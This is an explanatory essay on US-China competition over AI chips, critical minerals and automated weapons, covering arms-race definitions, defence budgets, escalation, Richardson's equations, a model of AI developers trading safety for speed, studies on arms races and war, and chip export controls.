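# Chips, critical minerals and automated weapons: how arms races over AI start, escalate and might be limited

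## What arms races, escalation and military automation mean

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their military power unusually fast, each mainly in response to the other. The usual examples are the battleships that Britain and Germany built before the First World War and the nuclear arsenals that the United States and the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Over the past decade, politicians, military officers and journalists have also applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to competition between the United States and China. The two countries compete for the specialised chips that train and run AI systems, the minerals used to make chips and weapons, and a lead in AI itself. Many observers fear that this competition will make a war more likely, or harder to stop, as machines take over decisions that people used to have time to think about.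 Some specialists share this fear but don't think the competition should be called an arms race.

### When a build-up counts as a race

Armed forces replace old equipment all the time, often with a particular opponent in mind, and most of this is ordinary modernisation. To distinguish it from an arms race, Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, based on how fast military spending grows. Wallace put the historical average at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. He also required that two or more states show abnormal growth at the same time, that their rivalry drive it rather than domestic politics, and that the states be roughly comparable in strength, with defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Other scholars use other thresholds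 or none, but most definitions include a build-up well above the normal pace.

Commercial competition, such as that between chatbot makers, differs from an arms race. A company that rushes out a better AI model is seeking customers and revenue, and the spending that grows is its own investment. The two kinds of competition overlap because armed forces buy from the same companies, and a government may support its national champions for military reasons.

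### Scharre's objection to the label

Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. He rejects the phrase "AI arms race" for two reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It is closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and most of its uses are civilian. He grants that a lead in such a technology can decide the fate of nations. In 1790 Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. On this view, countries may well be in a technology race, and military power is one of several things they could gain from it.

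His other reason is that military spending on AI is small. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American defence budget for 2020 included $5 billion for AI-related research and development, about 0.7% of a total above $700 billion. Private companies spent far more on AI, but little of that went into weapons, so counting it would make the word "arms" even less accurate.

Scharre nevertheless thinks the competition is dangerous. He describes it as a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. This need not end badly, because making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking, as the political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out. The danger is that the responses can leave everybody worse off. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas, and both sides suffered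 more while neither gained much military advantage.

Scharre expects the harm from AI to come through speed and poor testing. He cites Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster than American forces could, even if the decisions were bad. Each side would automate more to keep up, neither would gain, and both would have less control over the fighting. Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey evolving against each other.

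His main case on testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The case is good evidence that hurry leads to skipped tests and that skipped tests kill people. It is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and no foreign competitor was involved.

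### What the budgets of 2025 and 2026 change

The part of the argument about spending needs re-examining. The summary of podcast host Luisa Rodriguez's October 2025 interview with Scharre still put AI at roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and described the contest with China as one over which country's institutions could adopt the technology better.

The Pentagon's spending on autonomy is hard to count. Its budget request for fiscal year 2026 was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. That section also includes money for remotely operated machines, and *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how widely the funding was scattered. In April 2026 the Pentagon made a much larger request, set out in the *Overview* (2026) from the Department of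 War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The figures below count different things, so they give an order of magnitude but not an exact trend.

| Fiscal year | What the figure counts | Amount | Share of the defence budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI-related research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% | Scharre |
| 2026, request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion | about 1.3% | DefenseScoop |
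| 2027, whole request | AI and the command systems that use it | $58.5 billion | about 4% | Department of War |
| 2027, regular budget only | AI and the command systems that use it | at most $12.5 billion | about 1% | Department of War |

The last two rows differ by $46 billion, which is for government-owned AI data centres. The administration put this money in a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. It did the same with $39.2 billion of the $54.0 billion it wants for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

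Congress has shown little support for this. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion in its June 2026 bill and called the reconciliation plan "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate committee's bill, released in November, has $3 billion for the group and $6.2 billion in total for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reports that no reconciliation bill had advanced by then. Democrats had also just won both chambers in the midterm elections, which makes such a bill less likely. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, has also described the roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems as a one-time investment. But ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes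 $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that if Congress refuses, the Pentagon would consider giving up some costly conventional weapons to keep paying for drones, which could increase drones' share of the defense budget even if the total does not grow.

Wallace's own test uses total military spending, which gives a different picture of the United States. The Department of War had $861.9 billion in 2025 and $1,009.1 billion in 2026, an increase of 17%, and has asked for $1,450 billion in 2027, a further 44%. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but no plausible adjustment would bring either increase below 10%. However, the regular budget grew by only 1% in 2026, and nearly all the rest of that year's increase was one-off money from an earlier reconciliation law. Much of the 2027 request would also go to things that have little to do with a race in AI, such as $47 billion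 for munitions and $36 billion mostly for barracks and other buildings. An arms race also requires a second country to take part. China's government announced a 7.2% rise in its defence budget for 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race, although many outside analysts think the official budget omits a good deal of spending.

So Scharre's figure of 1% still matches what Congress is inclined to approve, but no longer what the American government wants to spend. His point about general-purpose technology has held up better, since a data centre is not a weapon even when an army owns it. But the Department of War now openly justifies its data centres as a way "to win the AI arms race". Scharre had warned officials against such language, arguing that it encourages other states to take shortcuts with safety.

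### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate when a government chooses it. In February 1917 Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that this would probably bring the United States into the war. Escalation is inadvertent when a government chooses an act without realising that it crosses a line for the other side. In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, believing that China would stay out, but China entered the war. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority chose the act. In August 1940 German bomber crews who had lost their way hit central London against orders, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night.

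The London case also shows how the types of escalation can combine, because the British reply was deliberate. A malfunctioning weapon could start the same kind of sequence. A weapon that works as intended can also cause inadvertent escalation if its commander releases it without knowing what the opponent will find intolerable.

In a crisis, each side's temptation to escalate depends on what a first strike would achieve. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. It was absent in June 1967, when Egypt's air force was exposed on its runways and Israel destroyed most of it in a morning. Nuclear powers try to avoid that position by maintaining a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Leaders also need decision time, which is the time left for people to judge and choose after a possible attack is detected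 and reported and before a response must begin. A government that believes its forces will survive can use that time to check a warning, but one that fears losing them may feel it has to act without checking.

### Who decides to attack

Military automation includes both decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends targets and actions, but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to an explainer by the Turkish news channel Anews. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced it is, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The UN talks on autonomous weapons cover only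 systems that meet this definition, and are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

People can also have different degrees of control over an autonomous function. Soldiers say a human is "in the loop" when the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. If the machine attacks unless a person stops it, the human is often said to be "on the loop". American warships have had an air-defence mode that works this way for decades, because missiles can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers generally say they want humans in the loop, but that this is not official US policy.

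A person with the power to intervene may still be too slow to control an automated weapon. If a system fires two seconds after it detects a target and its supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the situation, the supervisor can stop the next attack but not this one. Scharre compares people in this position to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but cannot play the ball. Requiring human approval has a different weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally in the loop but may add very little judgement.

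### Why chips and minerals come into it

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations to adjust billions of numbers, and running the model takes many more. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers fill data centres with thousands of chips that each perform thousands of calculations at once, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The processing power these chips supply is called compute. Armed forces need it too, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) criticises the scattered GPU clusters that different offices bought piecemeal. Chips and weapons also depend on critical minerals, materials that industry or defence needs and whose supply is easily disrupted. Gallium is used in the chips of modern radars, germanium in infrared lenses and antimony in ammunition. The rare earths, a group of 17 metals, are used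 to make the strong, compact magnets in drone motors and missile controls. Manufacturers often need only small amounts of these minerals, but substitutes tend to perform worse or take years to qualify. The same budget document requests $48.7 billion for critical minerals, slightly more than the administration wants for its AI data centres.

### The causal chain

The argument linking minerals to war is a chain of causes. Chips and minerals come from few suppliers, so governments try to secure them and keep them from rivals, often through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. This scarcity sharpens rivalry, which pushes armed forces to deploy AI before testing it properly. Automated forces act faster and leave people less time to decide. With less time, leaders make more mistakes, and a crisis escalates.

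None of these links is certain. A state without advanced chips may automate more slowly. Commanders dislike weapons that fail, so they have a reason to test them regardless of what the rival does. Better sensors and faster analysis can give leaders more time by warning them earlier. The full sequence is also less likely than any single link. If each of the four links had a 70% probability, independently of the others, the whole sequence would happen in about one case in four.

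But escalation does not need the whole sequence. Armed forces may rush a system into service even without a shortage of chips. Scarcity can also lead to war more directly through a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater power later. A state that expects to fall far behind in AI might therefore prefer to fight early. The proposed remedies address different links in the sequence. Limits on compute would act near the start, and they depend on verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement. A hotline between capitals, which would act near the end, is a confidence-building measure, meaning that it reduces misreading without limiting any weapon. Governments can set one up while still competing over everything else.

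## How rivalry turns into an arms race

Some rival states keep their armaments roughly level for decades, while others add weapons year after year. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to explain the difference mathematically. He published his first attempt in 1919, and later researchers have mostly built on his equations or argued against them.

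### Richardson's equations

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the model in its usual form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the arms of two countries, A and B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are their growth rates. The number k measures how strongly A reacts to B's arms. The number a measures what Richardson called fatigue, or how much the burden of A's existing arms slows further purchases. The number g stands for grievance, a constant push to arm that A would feel even if B had no weapons. The corresponding numbers for B are l, b and h.

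Arms stop growing when both speeds are zero, and the two countries settle at that point only if ab > kl. To see why, suppose A adds one unit of arms for some outside reason. B eventually responds with l/b units, and A responds to those with kl/ab units. Each round of reaction is therefore kl/ab times the size of the last, so the build-up dies away if kl/ab is below one and escalates if it is above one.

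If a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and both countries start with no arms, each settles at an arms level of 20 when the reaction strengths are k = l = 0.5. At 0.9, each settles at 100. At 1.1, neither settles, because the equations balance only at −100 and a country cannot have negative arms.

| Time since the start | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
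| 5 | 18 | 39 | 65 |
| 10 | 20 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 20 | 86 | 639 |
| 30 | 20 | 95 | 1,909 |

At first, an arms build-up that will level off looks much like one that won't. So we cannot tell which kind of rivalry a country is in from a year or two of very fast growth, such as that in the American defence budgets for 2026 and 2027.

The condition also depends on both countries. If A reacts with a strength of 2 and B with only 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the arms settle, at 150 for A and 70 for B. So one restrained country can stop a race that its rival would otherwise keep going. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair would be stable alone. If each country reacts to each of the others with a strength of 0.6, the arms of any two would settle, but with all three, each country's reactions add up to 1.2 and their arms grow without limit. China watches India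 as well as the United States, so a two-country model may leave out part of the pressure on China to arm.

Stability here means only that arms stop growing. Two countries could settle at an arms level of 100 and still have forces that tempt each of them to strike first in a crisis.

### How well the equations fit

Richardson compared his model with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support for the model. But spending can also grow exponentially for domestic reasons, such as the political influence of arms manufacturers, or because both countries are reacting to another country. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas thought the idea of action and reaction was "at least highly dubious". According to Smith, most surveys of the later research find little evidence that stable equations of this type describe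 real military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted such equations better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

AI makes Richardson's model harder to test, because x could stand for military budgets, stocks of chips or the abilities of the best AI system, and the theory doesn't specify which. Fatigue also works differently for AI. Congress has so far refused most of the money the Pentagon wants for drones, which is the kind of restraint Richardson had in mind. But private investors pay for most AI development, and they will spend less when they doubt they will make a profit, whatever taxpayers think.

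In 1999, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that Richardson's approach fails for military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition makes the next one more valuable. In such a race the leader's advantage grows, and the weaker side has a reason to switch to another kind of weapon. The race may also settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and an arms control agreement might move both countries from the high level to the low one. AI would have increasing returns if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

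Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The political scientist James Fearon likewise points out that the states in the model react automatically and never decide anything. After the Second World War, many researchers turned to game theory, especially the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does, so both arm, although both would be better off if neither did. If they play repeatedly, however, they may be able to sustain restraint, because each can punish the other later for cheating.

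### What makes a security dilemma severe

In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the American political scientist Robert Jervis named two conditions that make the security dilemma much worse in some periods than in others. One is that attack has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy an enemy's forces or take its territory than to protect one's own. A state then has to spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. This raises k and l in Richardson's equations, and in the example above they become dangerous when they reach one.

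The other condition is that offensive and defensive arms look alike. Medieval rulers could tell a castle from a siege gun, and a castle could not be used to invade a neighbour. When states can tell the two kinds of arms apart, a peaceful state can buy only defences, and its neighbours can see that it has done so. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage and states cannot make this distinction.

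AI built for defence looks almost the same as AI built for attack. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the data centre that trained it looks the same either way. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent may sincerely see this lead as defensive, but an official in Beijing who has to plan for the worst would see a rival with better tools for cyberattack.

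It is much less clear whether AI favours attack, and the answer probably varies by use. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it deadly to mass troops and vehicles near the front, which has mostly helped the defender. In cyberspace, an attacker needs to find only one flaw, but a defender can search its own code for flaws first. AI would favour attack most dangerously if it helped a state find and destroy an opponent's hidden nuclear forces. Speed might also favour whoever moves first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He also said that concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war are still lacking.

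*The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) lists John Mearsheimer and Jonathan Shimshoni among the scholars who doubt that the balance between attack and defence explains much. One reason for caution is that governments misjudge the balance. In 1914 most European general staffs expected attack to bring a quick victory, but machine guns and trenches stopped their armies. A mistaken belief that AI favours the attacker could have similar effects, because governments arm according to what they believe.

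### A race that trades safety for speed

In an AI race, a competitor can also get ahead by skipping safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice and assumes that the first true AI would be so powerful that only the first team to build it matters.

The model has n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the losers' enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

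The maximum μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If it is large, the more capable team usually wins, and a team gains little by cutting corners. If it is close to zero, risk-taking decides the race and no team takes any precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses complete safety.

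When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to have a chance of winning. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins and only its lead over the second team matters. If that lead is Δ, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is the most caution it can take without making it worthwhile for the second team to take more risk to overtake it. The table gives the probability of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when μ = 2.

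| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity lowers the risk or leaves it at zero in every version of the model. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

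The result that attracted most attention, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, depends heavily on the set-up. The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. That seemed close to reality in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI or which method would work. AI companies can now compare their models on public tests, so the relevant cases today are the last two columns, and either can be the riskier. With μ = 1, two teams and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everything is public. The model also keeps enmity fixed while it changes what the teams know, but secrecy can create distrust, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The model is therefore a poor argument for states to hide their progress from each other.

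Every version of the model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down. But some safety work makes a product more reliable, which customers and commanders want. To the extent that this is true, competition would reward some precautions. The model also assumes that the race has a single finish, after which nobody can catch up, and that a disaster harms every team equally. A team that expected the damage to fall mainly on its rivals would take greater risks than the table shows.

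### "Whoever wins SI wins"

The danger of such a race depends partly on how much the competitors think they would lose by coming second. President Donald Trump has portrayed that loss as very large. "Whoever wins AI, whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligent wins," he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that he had already used nearly the same words about AI when he rejected industry calls to slow down. At the White House a week after the UN speech, he said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and that he doubted anyone could come second, according to *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper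 MK.

Trump did not say when this race would end or how anyone would know who had won. Arms races have no set end, and the race over AI may not have one either. If other countries can copy each advance within months, the winner gets only a temporary lead. Trump's view makes more sense if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because then a small lead could grow until nobody could close it. The disagreement over whether second place is worth anything is mainly about whether a lead would last. A government that believes second place is worth nothing has a strong reason to cut corners, and if it is also losing, it might even consider a preventive war.

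The size of the gap between the United States and China matters too. Trump says that the United States is ahead "by a lot". In November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them. Neither man gave a measurement, and both were defending their own government's policies. Bessent was also talking about chips rather than the quality of AI models, and a country with weaker chips can use more of them, or rent better ones in foreign data centres unless export controls prevent it. One could measure the gap in models directly by counting how many months earlier an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The result would depend on the tests used and on whether unreleased models were counted.

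In the version of the model where everyone knows everything, a big lead makes the leader safer. Even with enmity at its maximum of 1, a team with a lead of 1 or more can take every precaution and still win. So if Trump is right about the American lead, he has a reason under this model to accept a slower pace, at least until China begins to catch up. The danger is greatest when the two leading teams are almost level, and those teams may both be American. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies, and a large national lead would not stop them from cutting corners to beat each other. How many corners they would cut depends on how much each minds losing to the other. The model doesn't cover this properly because enmity is the same between every pair of teams.

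### Do arms races lead to war?

Lord Grey, who was foreign secretary when Britain went to war in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". The opposite view goes back to the Roman advice to prepare for war if you want peace. Its supporters usually cite the 1930s. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* summarizes their argument that the Second World War happened because Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

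Michael Wallace, whose test for an arms race the previous section used, made the first well-known attempt to settle whether arms races lead to war by counting cases. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), he looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates to get an index. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

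Wallace's result was stronger than his evidence justified. According to Miller's (2025) review of the debate, Wallace never published his arms race measure and others could not reproduce it. The measure could also count a build-up by one country as a race. It multiplied the two countries' growth rates in spending, so growth of 25% in one and 4% in the other gave the same score, 100, as growth of 10% in both. Most of the wars he counted came from the two world wars, which he split into many pairs of countries, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had been going on for years.

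Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, corrected the coding and repeated the test for disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars began without one. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent relationship between mutual build-ups and war. The 77% figure is weak evidence against a relationship, because arms races could make war more likely even if most wars began without one. In one of Diehl's re-analyses, disputes after an arms race were about twice as likely as other disputes to become wars, but only 3 wars followed an arms race, and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

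In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), the political scientist Susan Sample tried to resolve the disagreement by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant relationship between arms races and escalation in every combination, and it held when she removed the controversial cases from the world wars. Miller has since run a similar count on 2,324 confrontations between long-standing rivals, defining a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths. He warns readers not to rely uncritically on his measure of build-ups because he is still working on it.

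| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, one re-analysis | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one re-analysis | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Sample's and Miller's figures suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if an arms race came before it. Roughly three-quarters of the disputes that followed arms races still ended without war, so Grey was wrong to say "inevitably".

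Counting disputes also misses cases in which an arms race deters a country from starting one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, therefore identified arms races between rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what deterrence would produce. They also tried to account for the possibility that hostility causes both the arming and the fighting. Researchers still disagree about whether that is enough, since governments that expect a war have good reason to arm.

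The strongest recent evidence against the view that military spending leads to war is *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which covers 161 countries over 75 years. In its data, higher military spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the following two or three years. A 12% increase in spending went with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. This is a very small reduction, from 26% of years in conflict to about 25.5%. Most of the reduction came from fewer civil wars. The risk fell by 3.6% in democracies but rose by 0.84% in autocracies.

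Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of countries and found that more joint spending went with less conflict a decade later, but only when they included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. They found no significant effect on direct fighting. Their study is mostly about ordinary changes in spending, and the average change from one year to the next was 12%. Wallace and his successors were looking for rapid build-ups by two rivals at once, so both sets of findings could be right. Benmelech and Monteiro's other main result is that higher spending makes wars deadlier, with 1.8% more battle deaths a year for a 12% increase.

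It is unclear how far these findings apply to the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, which Sample's later work suggests may weaken the link between arms races and war. All these studies also measure military build-ups rather than computing power or the quality of AI models, over which the two countries compete largely through private companies.

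## How chip export controls work and what they have done

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese companies and armed forces. It can try this because every advanced AI chip depends on a few companies, nearly all of them American or based in places friendly to the United States. In the previous section's race model, a wider lead makes the race safer, but the controls may not slow China down and could make it try harder.

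### From design file to data centre

Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most AI chips, has no chip factory. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, then send the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or add more.

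The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. After printing, TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Server makers then build the chips into racks for data centres.

The shares in this table are rounded industry estimates, mostly for 2025.

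| Step | Main suppliers | Share | American or allied control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over three-quarters of AI chip sales | Licences for chips above a performance limit |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | About three-quarters together | Licences for software to design the newest type of transistor |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All EUV machines | The Dutch government lets no EUV machines go to China |
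| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Well over half together | Licences for tools going to China's advanced factories |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced processors | Checks on who designed each chip |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all HBM, over half of it from SK Hynix | Licences for HBM going to China |
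| Data centres | American cloud companies and many local operators | No dominant supplier abroad | Licences where Chinese companies rent a lot of compute |

ASML and TSMC are not American companies, so the United States regulates their exports partly through its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, and almost every chip factory uses American tools. The rule works best when the other government cooperates, but the Netherlands and Japan have sometimes agreed to weaker export controls than the United States wanted.

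### Performance limits and blacklists

American regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 2022 rule set the limit at 4,800, just below the older A100. The limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and kept exporting them.

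| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 600 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then only with a licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
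| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Blocked |

The October 2023 rules dropped the condition on link speed and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes them as an effort to close loopholes. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose performance rating was just below the 2,400 at which the new rules would have covered it. It was slow at arithmetic, but its memory was faster than the H100's. This made it useful for running models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue.

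A licence requirement can be close to a ban or fairly mild, depending on how officials treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why the sale should go ahead. Case-by-case review leaves more room for approval and lets a government change its policy without changing the list of chips.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports by customer rather than by product. Listed companies generally need a licence for any American goods that the export rules cover, and officials refuse applications by default. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it suspects of diverting chips to China, and six affiliates. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the listing lacked a designation extending it to foreign-made goods. Without it, he argued, the listing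 would barely affect purchases of Nvidia chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware countered in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap affects only weaker chips.

Controls on equipment work more slowly because a factory that already has its machines can keep using them, though it needs spare parts and skilled maintenance. Since 2022 the United States has also barred American citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 entities to its blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

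### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| 17 October 2023 | It restricts the A800 and H800 and requires licences for about 40 countries |
| 2 December 2024 | It adds HBM and more equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
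| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows H200 sales to China, with 25% going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | The Commerce Department licenses 879,868 chips for Chinese companies |
| 16 November 2026 | It releases a rule on overseas data centres and five more countries, in force from 19 November |
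| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled some AI models' weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The administration dropped the rule amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule had no replacement for eighteen months.

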